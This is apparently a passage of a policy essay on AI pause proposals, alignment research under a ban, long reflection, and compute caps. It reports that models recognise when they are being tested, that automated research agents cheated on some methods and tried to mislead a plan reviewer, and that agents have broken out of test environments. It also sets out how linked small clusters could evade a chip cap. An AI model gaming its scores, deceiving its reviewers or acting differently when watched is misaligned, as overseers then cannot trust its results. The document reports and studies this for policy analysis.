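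Alignment research is hard to separate from commercial AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made language models less likely to say harmful things and also made them much easier to sell.

### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the classic case for doing safety research on the most capable models available. Some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, so they must be able to argue well. Researchers also need to know how a method's results change as models grow. If large models are dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from studying them.

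Anthropic sells frontier models, so this argument suited its business. But the company also considered a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right response might be to concentrate on safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime". It evidently thought safety research could still be of some use during a halt.

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, used the same reasoning to argue against a ban. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they have to build it, see how it fails and correct it. A pause would have confined alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought people could already align "pretty well". Belrose also saw the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of accidental pause. Researchers then had no general systems to study, and in Belrose's view most of the theory they produced was useless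 or misleading. Belrose expected a real pause to bring back those conditions and leave researchers unable to disprove plausible but false ideas.

*Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 debate in which Belrose's essay appeared, reports Daniel Filan's objection that Bostrom's early theoretical work got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. The post concluded that some of the theory had been useful but most of the practical speculation seemed outdated.

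Even if Belrose is right about those years, they are a poor guide to what a ban would do today. Researchers before 2020 had no general models, whereas a ban now would leave today's researchers with hundreds, including some far stronger than GPT-4. If the rules allowed experiments on existing agents, researchers could study systems that work for hours and sometimes break out of their test environments. So Anthropic's argument for access to near-human systems was stronger against a pause in 2023 than it is against one now.

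The argument that alignment researchers need to study stronger systems applies at every level of ability, because the next system might always behave differently. Anyone who accepts it every time will never find a good time to stop. If MIRI is right that the hardest problems appear only in systems whose failure humanity could not recover from, researchers would have to build such a system to study those problems.

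### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that o3 and later models had reasoned more about being tested as OpenAI trained them to be more capable. The increase appeared across many environments. OpenAI also acknowledged that evaluation awareness had already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

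This is good evidence for the frontier argument, since researchers who had studied only older models could have underestimated the problem. But the problem also appears in models below the frontier. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on 15 freely available models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity, to see whether the models distinguished tests from real use. The signal grew with model size according to a power law, so each doubling in size multiplied it by about the same factor. If that held for larger models, researchers could use small ones to forecast the problem.

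The earlier result may not hold. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) objects that the earlier experiment typically covered only one or two sizes from each model family. When the researchers tested more sizes per family, they found that the signal of evaluation awareness did not rise steadily with size. In two families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the signal was also clearest in late layers of the smaller models but in early layers of the larger ones. A probe trained on a small model and put in the same place in a large one might therefore miss the signal.

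A tool-only regime would allow both experiments, because they needed only existing models. But researchers would lose the chance to test a forecast on the next, larger model. Companies could partly make up for this by sharing the model copies they saved at different stages of past training runs, which would let outsiders see how the awareness developed without training a new model.

### Automated alignment researchers

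In August 2026 Chen and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reported on agents that do alignment research. They gave the agents ten faults to fix, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, chose a method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

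In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents reduced all ten faults they worked on. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also improved scores on tests the agents had not been trying to pass, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten main runs, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them, so Anthropic's summary of the results as improvement "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. The check meant to reject harmful methods could miss drops of that size because it used only 200 questions.

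The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving new agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

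The contest was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test an idea and revise it, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. Choosing the highest of many imprecise scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of 5 points, the top one would look about 13 points better than it was. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than the people in the study.

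In Anthropic's most striking comparison, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six people's proposals, while the agents' figure is the average of the best results from several runs. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The difference in cost is more impressive. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training.

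In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This is closer to what people would need to do with superintelligence, because a weaker system was correcting a stronger one. After 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the two models were nearly equal, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability. Sonnet was also trying to raise the same score that the researchers reported, so that score was not an independent test.

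Other work from 2026 supports this. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and other faults. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using language models to research how to oversee systems smarter than people. The agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher.

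All these automated researchers are general agents, or close to it, because they choose their own methods and can work for days without help. A ban on general agents would stop them unless it exempted existing agents. The British bill would make automated AI research a crime. A computation cap would affect them much less. Half an hour on one of the chips in the study is at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the agents could have tested all 1,601 of their methods without reaching the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

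People could still do much of this work with tools. Suppose a tool suggested each method and wrote the code, and a researcher spent 30 minutes checking it and starting the run. Testing 1,601 methods would take about 800 hours, or 20 weeks for one person. For short experiments like these, a ban would slow the research and make it more expensive, but not end it.

Governments could instead license research agents in sealed laboratories. But an agent that can improve a model's honesty score could probably also improve its hacking score if someone changed the target, so each licensed laboratory would have a system for making AI more capable.

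The agents also need supervision. A monitor caught them cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods, usually by rerunning a method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. In a separate project, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

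### Too weak to help or too risky to trust

Some people argue that a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues replied in 2025, before the automated studies, that early general systems may be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence. Stronger systems would have a better chance, but developers would have to build them before anyone knew how to make them safe.

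The plan could still work if some systems were both capable enough to help and safe enough to use. They might already be aligned, or people might get useful work out of misaligned ones through strict monitoring and containment, an approach known as AI control. MIRI thinks both are unlikely. Even if one were true, it would be hard to be sure, and MIRI considers it irresponsible to stake everything on it.

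The August results count somewhat against this, because they show that existing agents can do useful alignment research under supervision, even though some of them cheat. But every task came with a score that didn't depend on human judgement, and nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence would stay loyal once people could no longer stop it. Chen and colleagues doubt that their results will carry over to work that people find hard to judge. They also cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such work, because people may not notice their mistakes. So MIRI's objection still stands for the problems MIRI cares about most.

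MIRI argues that researchers need time, and that nobody knows how much. It thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

Whether a ban gives them more *useful* time depends on how much it slows them down. Suppose that without a ban superintelligence would arrive in t years, and that automated researchers would multiply the alignment work done each year by a. Under a ban lasting T years, research continues at a fraction r of today's pace. The ban produces more research in total if

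rT > at.

If t is 5 years and agents don't speed up research (a = 1), a 30-year ban allows more alignment research as long as research keeps more than a sixth of its present pace. If agents make research ten times as productive, the ban allows less even if research continues at its present pace, because five years with agents produce as much as 50 without them.

The disagreement is largely about a, which probably differs between problems. It could be ten or more for sycophancy, which researchers can measure in half an hour, and barely above one for a problem that nobody knows how to score. The value of r also varies, and may be close to zero for faults that appear only in forbidden systems. Even a very long ban would then contribute little to fixing those faults.

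### Scientist AI

Bengio's "Scientist AI" is meant to be a capable research assistant that isn't an agent. It develops his 2023 proposal for a system that answers questions without acting, and LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025, is working on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes three uses for it, one of which is helping people build superintelligent AI more safely. Using agents for that work would be particularly dangerous.

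*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using software to separate what people claim from what is true in an AI system's training data. If a web page states that a drug is harmless, the software records that a certain author wrote this on a certain date, and leaves open whether the drug is harmless. It records as facts only things like direct measurements and proven statements. A system trained on this data should learn to explain why people lie or seek power without learning to imitate them.

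A neural network, the "predictor", then learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given all the data. It can answer directly or first generate intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, and take their probabilities into account. Its training depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, not on what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariance". The training therefore does not reward the predictor for influencing anyone, whereas a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them.

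Finally, separate code uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a set limit.

The latest result, which LawZero published in July 2026, is a proof that under certain assumptions this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite the check. To cause such harm, the predictor would have to understate the danger consistently across many questions. Suppose a predictor had a one in ten chance of understating the danger on each of 20 questions. If its errors were independent, the chance of understating it on all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But if a single flaw in the training process could cause all 20 errors, the chance might be one in ten. The proof is more general than this example, but it also relies on dangerous predictors being rare and on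 nothing in the training favouring them.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind its proof. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor as a component. Bengio and colleagues list what a method for separating claims from facts must do, but they haven't provided a finished one. For now, the result is a reason to try the approach but doesn't show that it works.

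If the predictor did work, researchers under a ban could describe a training method for an agent that nobody had built and ask how likely the agent would be to resist being switched off. But the predictor could learn only from evidence about systems that had already existed, so its estimate for a much stronger one might be close to 50%, which would be uninformative but safer than false reassurance. Bengio also accepts, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that such a system might withhold what it knows, though he argues that it would not lie.

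LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail that judges another system's planned actions and blocks the harmful ones. Testing this properly would require an agent for the predictor to monitor. Researchers could begin by checking whether the predictor would have blocked harmful actions in time, using records of what today's agents did, including the ones that broke into other companies.

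A regime that restricted only autonomy would allow Scientist AI. MIRI's computation cap might keep it too weak to be much help, and a ban on superintelligence would rule out its most capable versions. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent, as with Bengio's 2023 design, so governments would have reason to control access to the trained model even if it was harmless on its own.

### Progress, money and people

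Researchers under a ban could not show that a method works on a forbidden system, but they could show that they can predict how well methods carry over to stronger models. A team might develop a method on models with a billion parameters, publish a forecast of how well it will work on a model a hundred times larger, and have another team test the forecast. A long record of accurate forecasts would be much stronger evidence than the 4.7-fold jump in the August study. Relying on that record would still require extrapolating beyond the largest existing model, so it is hard to make alignment progress a condition for ending the ban.

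Reliably finding faults that another team had hidden would count as progress too, especially if the same methods also found faults nobody had planted. Higher scores on public benchmarks would count for less, since benchmarks cover only known faults.

Failed alignment research would also be informative. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if alignment turned out to be insoluble, the failure of safety techniques would be a key sign of it. If 20 years of well-funded research produced only methods that broke down on larger models, that would be a good reason to keep the ban.

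Alignment research can progress under a ban on general agents only if someone pays for it. AI companies now fund a good deal of this research, and a ban would take away some of their income and much of their commercial reason to care about alignment. Donors can replace part of the money. LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). But 1,000 researchers working 2,000 hours a year at $150 an hour would cost $300 million annually, about ten times what LawZero raised. Governments could easily afford that, but private donors might lose interest well before the ban had lasted 30 years, particularly if it was working and AI no longer seemed urgent.

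Researchers might not stay in a country that paused AI development. Belrose predicted that the least safety-conscious would leave for countries without a pause, or work remotely for laboratories there. The more careful ones would remain, but they would be studying older systems while others built new ones. Under a worldwide ban, researchers would have nowhere to do frontier work legally. Thousands of people who had been making AI more capable would need other work, and alignment research would suit many of them.

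Belrose also expected governments to require approval for safety research, in case it made AI more capable, and thought this would slow the research much as drug regulation slows medicine. Scher and colleagues propose that governments interview researchers to check that they are not working on forbidden topics. Talented people might put up with this for a few years but not for a whole career, and a young scientist could reasonably prefer a field where it is legal to try new methods. Guaranteed funding, quick approvals and access to the strongest existing models would make it easier to keep such people in the field.

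## Could the time be used to decide what future people want?

People could learn from alignment research how to make a superintelligence do what they intend, but they would still have to decide what to intend. Some philosophers think humanity should work that out before it takes any step it cannot undo, in a "long reflection" that might last centuries. A tool-only regime would postpone some irreversible steps and leave people in charge while they thought. However, it would not provide the safety that a reflection lasting centuries needs, and nobody knows how people would tell that they had reflected enough.

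### From Ord's three phases to "viatopia"

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes a strategy in which humanity first reaches existential security, then holds the long reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential. He describes existential security as "a place of safety", where existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping the risk low is the more demanding requirement, as his figures in *What is existential security* show. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

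Ord expects the reflection to take centuries or more. William MacAskill, a philosopher who promoted the idea with him, used to imagine it taking much longer. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes him picturing perhaps 10 billion people debating the meaning of life and similar questions for 10,000 years. He considered that "absolutely nothing" because humanity might last for billions of years.

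MacAskill (2025) has since broadened his view. In *Better Futures*, he separates humanity's chance of surviving this century from the value of the future if it does survive. Suppose the chance is 80%, and the future if humanity survives would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the best future's value (20 percentage points times 10%). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 72% (80% times 90 percentage points), or 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. If they are roughly right, people have a reason to wait even after they learn how to make AI obey them.

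MacAskill, now at the research organisation Forethought, treats the long reflection as one version of a more general goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls this goal viatopia, a stage at which people may not yet know what the best future is but are well placed to reach something close to it. He thinks societies can prepare for the future much as a teenager can tell that a good education will help before she has any idea what career she wants. His provisional list of useful conditions includes a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments win over time.

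### What people would have to settle

Population ethics compares futures that contain different numbers of people. Total utilitarians think that every extra happy life makes the world better, so for them the fall in family size over the past two centuries may be an enormous loss. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four. Others see no loss, because the people who were never born don't exist to miss out. Governments can mostly ignore this dispute today, but it would matter a great deal to a civilisation deciding whether to fill other galaxies with people.

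The moral status of digital minds may be even harder to decide. Engineers might one day create conscious software that never complains and even enjoys serving people, and doing so could still be wrong. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

People would also have to decide how to use space and how to share power. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and almost all other resources people could ever use lie outside the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that the first country or company to seize resources in space could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. Control of superintelligence carries a similar danger, because whoever aligned it would choose whose orders it followed and might become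 something like a world government.

A ban on general agents would postpone only some of these decisions. It would prevent the most extreme concentration of power, at least while the ban lasted. But rockets would keep improving, and the United States already takes a very permissive view of private companies extracting resources in space. Nobody knows whether a system has to be an agent to be conscious, so developers could conceivably create tools that suffer without breaking any rule. Governments would need separate laws for these problems. MacAskill suggests, for example, a clause making any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement.

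### Time without security

Aguirre requires a "meaningful global dialogue" before going further, which is a much more modest version of the long reflection. People would only have to decide whether to take the next step, not work out the ultimate good. Keep the Future Human does not specify who would take part or how long the dialogue should last.

Ord's period of reflection begins after the danger has passed, but a tool-only regime exists because the danger remains. Inspectors would have to keep finding illegal training runs while everyone else reflected, and nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics would remain threats.

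How much this matters depends on the length of the reflection. At the invented 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe used in the earlier examples, humanity would have a 95% chance of getting through a 50-year reflection, a 74% chance of getting through 300 years, and about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 years. A few decades of reflection under a ban might be a reasonable gamble, but to have a 90% chance of completing MacAskill's original version, people would first have to cut the annual risk to roughly one in 95,000.

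MacAskill's early version also assumed that people would have much better technology. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes him expecting "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", which a tool-only regime might forbid. Bostrom has speculated that even the best human philosophers can only just do philosophy, like dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, people could spend centuries on questions that a superintelligence would answer quickly. But they would have to build the superintelligence first, which would mean making one of the biggest decisions before the reflection began.

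Stocker doubts that people could remove the worst risks without making some of the decisions they were supposed to be reflecting on. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Long reflection* also objects that reducing existential risk and keeping options open often conflict, so it may make little sense to treat them as separate stages. For example, a tool-only treaty that gave the United States and China control over the world's AI chips would settle part of the question of how to share power before anyone had discussed it.

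### Would people's views improve?

Tools could help people think and argue. Keep The Future Human describes an AI system that would let residents "talk to a city" by questioning it about the views and needs it had gathered from millions of people. Other tools could mediate disputes, help hostile groups understand each other's real concerns, or trace a claim back to the original data. Forecasting tools might show voters the likely results of each choice. Aguirre thinks that current AI can mediate disputes but that market incentives will not produce the tools.

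Google DeepMind has tested a mediator of this kind on several thousand people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the model was designed to find agreement, and a group can agree on something false or unjust.

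The same technology can also make public debate worse. Aguirre acknowledges that AI has done this so far, and he expects companies to use it for personalised persuasion and addictive content. A tool-only regime would allow these uses unless governments also regulated them.

More reflection might drive people further apart. Forethought compares this to two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. People agree today that health and wealth are good partly because both help with almost any goal. Once everyone had plenty, they would have to decide what to do with it. Even two utilitarians who wanted only to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences were best and which kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently.

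Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, the correct view might seem so alien that few people would want to act on it. If they don't, people with different starting values have little reason to reach the same view.

Past moral progress is only weak evidence that moral views will keep improving. People judge history by modern values, so it naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Some of the clearest improvements also happened because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens, which people slaughter at a rate of about 200 million a day, cannot do that, and neither can people who do not yet exist or digital minds designed to be content. Ordinary politics could continue under a tool-only regime for decades without giving much weight to any of these groups.

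Greater wealth might not help much either. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of those earnings.

People who disagree about what the future should be like can still achieve a good one if they can bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Such arguments helped persuade MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

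A bargain like this works only if neither side can seize everything or extort the other. People might therefore make better use of a tool-only period by building institutions that protect minorities and enforce agreements than by looking for one answer everyone accepts.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would require far too much control. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, notes that societies often change irreversibly without anyone deciding they should. Many people make small, similar choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo, as with the spread of the car. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. In excerpts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he writes that it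 "really would deserve the name 'world government'".

He also expects the arrangement to change people's values. People would get used to a static world of philosophical discussion, and many would come to consider it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the arrangement might continue forever.

Ord does not want a single world government. In a passage Hanson quotes, he guesses that humanity would be safer with the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, just enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Such rules might prevent a catastrophe but would not stop the gradual changes that worry Hanson.

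In replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought a long reflection could allow many changes that were hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out those that were impossible to reverse even in principle. The response was that reversibility depends on how much people are willing to spend, and that if they spend enough, perhaps only total extinction is irreversible. Another commenter agreed that an endless reflection would be bad but preferred it to destruction by AI. Others pointed out that human societies barely changed for most of history, so people may adapt to a static world quite easily. That makes a long reflection more feasible, but it also supports Hanson's fear that nobody would end it.

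Hanson's argument about world government is much weaker against a tool-only regime, because such a regime would hold back one technology and let the rest of society keep changing. He allows that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times". One commenter asked whether a decades-long moratorium on transformative AI, lasting until governments agreed to end it, would count as a long reflection. The commenter thought such a moratorium could happen if an AI catastrophe had already persuaded the American and Chinese governments, and expected most other progress to continue.

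The argument about vetoes still applies, because under MIRI's draft treaty either the United States or China could block any lasting change in the limits. One commenter doubted that people would wait thousands of years for a technology with strong personal benefits, such as a treatment for ageing, while philosophers debated it. General agents would be similarly hard to postpone, because they make money and might help to cure diseases.

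### Assemblies and fixed periods

Citizens' assemblies take weeks or months instead of centuries. From 2016 to 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered, among other things, the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. After five weekends of evidence and discussion, 64% of those voting supported allowing abortion for any reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The assembly helped a divided country make a difficult moral decision, but we can't tell from its final vote how many members had changed their minds.

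A 2019 experiment called America in One Room did measure this. Researchers surveyed more than 500 American voters before and after a long weekend of discussion, and compared them with a control group that did not attend. Republicans became less keen on cutting the number of refugees, and Democrats less keen on some expensive spending programmes. The two sides moved closer on many of the issues that had divided them most.

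These results are decent evidence that a well-organised discussion can change people's considered views within days, but weaker evidence that the new views are better. The participants also discussed concrete policies using balanced briefing papers, and nobody knows what a balanced briefing on digital minds would contain. The results do not contradict Moorhouse and MacAskill, because a weekend's discussion might bring people's views closer together by clearing up misunderstandings, even if centuries of reflection on first principles moved them further apart.

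Aguirre's global dialogue could begin with an assembly of this sort. In 2021 organisers used a lottery to recruit 100 people from around the world for a Global Assembly on climate change, timed for that year's UN summit. Governments did not have to follow its advice. An assembly on superintelligence would probably need at least a right to a published reply from governments.

Another option is a fixed period of public deliberation before each increase in the computation limit. With a year before each of the seven steps from 10²⁴ to above 10²⁷ FLOP, the deliberation would take seven years. About 5% of the people alive at the start would die in that time, whereas nobody alive today would see the end of a reflection that lasted centuries. Stocker suggests that people may need to do moral philosophy in a real setting rather than in a vacuum, which favours going step by step. People who had lived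 alongside the first licensed agents would have a better idea of what they were being asked to accept. But a government that had already made up its mind could just wait for the year to pass.

Forethought also proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless legislators reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It started under interim agreements, and the promise of later negotiations helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

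Automatic expiry would suit a ban on general agents less well than the rules that came after it, such as licences for powerful systems or early decisions about AI rights. If the ban expired automatically, deadlock over renewing it could cause it to lapse.

### Technical and moral readiness

Solving alignment would make people technically ready for superintelligence, but they might still not be wise enough to use it well. *The Long (Self-)Correction* takes a particularly strict view, arguing that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, including aligned AI that would sincerely help them to think. In its view, humans have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. Fixing these flaws would take a long time and might not succeed.

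There is no agreed test for that kind of readiness. Widespread moral agreement might only reflect pressure to conform. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People's views might stop changing only because they had stopped thinking about them. If a panel of wise judges were to decide, someone wise would have to appoint it. If people overestimate their own judgement, their belief that they are ready is poor evidence that they are.

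No experiment could show that humanity had chosen the wrong population ethics. Technical readiness is also hard to judge, but researchers can at least test their forecasts of how an alignment method will work on a larger model.

Making wisdom a condition for lifting a ban would make a temporary restriction more likely to become permanent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers solve alignment within 50 years, and a 10% chance that people agree by then that they are wise enough. If the two are independent and the ban requires both, there is only a 5% chance that the conditions for lifting it are met in that time.

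A narrower condition would be easier to apply. Before legalising general agents, governments could require a treaty on claims in space, legal protection for AI systems that might be conscious, and safeguards to stop any company or country from using such agents to seize power. People would only have to agree on rules that kept several futures possible, not on which future was best. Officials could check whether those rules were in force, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the rules would still bind anyone who controlled a superintelligence.

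## How fast would technical progress weaken a fixed limit?

A limit written in FLOP weakens whenever researchers find better ways to train AI, because the same amount of computation then produces a more capable model. If methods kept improving at their recent pace, then within about one to four years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that now take 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A ban meant to last for decades would therefore need more than a fixed limit.

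MIRI's draft treaty is the best test case because its limits are strict and exact. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²², and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored sites. Finke, who assumes a similar cap, accepts that the cap alone would not pause progress, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models.

### The formula and its rates

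Suppose algorithmic progress divides the computation needed for a given capability by g each year. A capability that takes C₀ FLOP today falls under a limit L after

t = log(C₀ / L) / log g

years. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP is a hundredfold fall, which takes 4.2 years if g is 3. A capability at the very edge of the ban today would by then need no approval from anyone.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, and assumes that methods improve exponentially and are equally good in every laboratory. One of its authors, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, now calls the second assumption "clearly false" and acknowledges a criticism that growth could be up to nine times slower. However, *The nature of LLM algorithmic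 progress (v2)* collects three other estimates of between three and four times a year, although one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold rate. The researchers put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To convert gains in capability into savings in computation, they needed to know how much extra computation improves a model when the methods stay the same. They had suitable data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the rate ranged from fourfold using the Llama 2 data to twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 data.

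The sixtyfold rate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training computation between 2023 and 2025. The yearly rates at individual levels ran from about 2× to about 30,000×, with a weighted average of roughly 60× and a median of 16×. The author expected 20× for the following year. In the comments, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that "reasoning" models use more computation to answer each question, which offsets some of the savings in training. The critic still forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall in training computation over the next year.

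| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source | Stated range | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.5 to 64, as Epoch AI gives it from updated data | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1 to 50 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, author's best guess | 2 to 50 | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI, author's expectation | 2 to 200 | 1.5 years |
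| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | Not stated | 1.1 years |

The ranges are so wide that no treaty should rely on one rate. At 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold fall would take 11 years. At fiftyfold a year, it would take about 14 months.

### Catching up is easier than going further

These estimates mix two kinds of progress. One is reaching a known capability with less computation, and the other is reaching a capability no model has had before.

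Models trained with much less compute can catch up within months. The Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B took nearly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well above MIRI's limit. Seven and a half months later, a Qwen3 model trained with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP outperformed it. The treaty would allow a training run of that size with approval.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the computation needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. Progress at the frontier depends much more on computation than on shared algorithmic improvements. Those improvements made training only 7.5 times more efficient overall, while the computation used at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. The analysis leaves out reasoning models, so it may understate recent gains from better methods.

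Part of the difference comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computation. Under a ban, developers could still distill the strongest existing models, but nobody could legally train a stronger one. The cap would therefore probably weaken quickly for models up to the level of today's best and more slowly for models beyond it. This makes a fixed cap better suited to delaying superintelligence than to preventing more people from building agents like today's.

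Slower progress could still add up over a long ban. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training computation held constant, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. Better methods alone would then cover the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, about 1.05 units, in about three and a half years instead of two.

### What sixteen chips can do

The 16-chip rule is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use half that capacity. Sixteen H100s would then do 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast.

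A small unmonitored cluster could already exceed the monitoring threshold, and its owner would need only enough time to reach the banned level. Better methods would shorten that time. If methods improved threefold each year, then after four years, a capability that once took those chips four years to produce would take them 18 days.

Faster chips would not loosen this rule directly, because it counts computing power in H100-equivalents, but they would make the permitted amount cheaper, so more people could own it. A group could also try to link many small clusters. A hundred linked clusters, with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The treaty would ban them as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to find a hundred separate sites.

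### Sudden jumps

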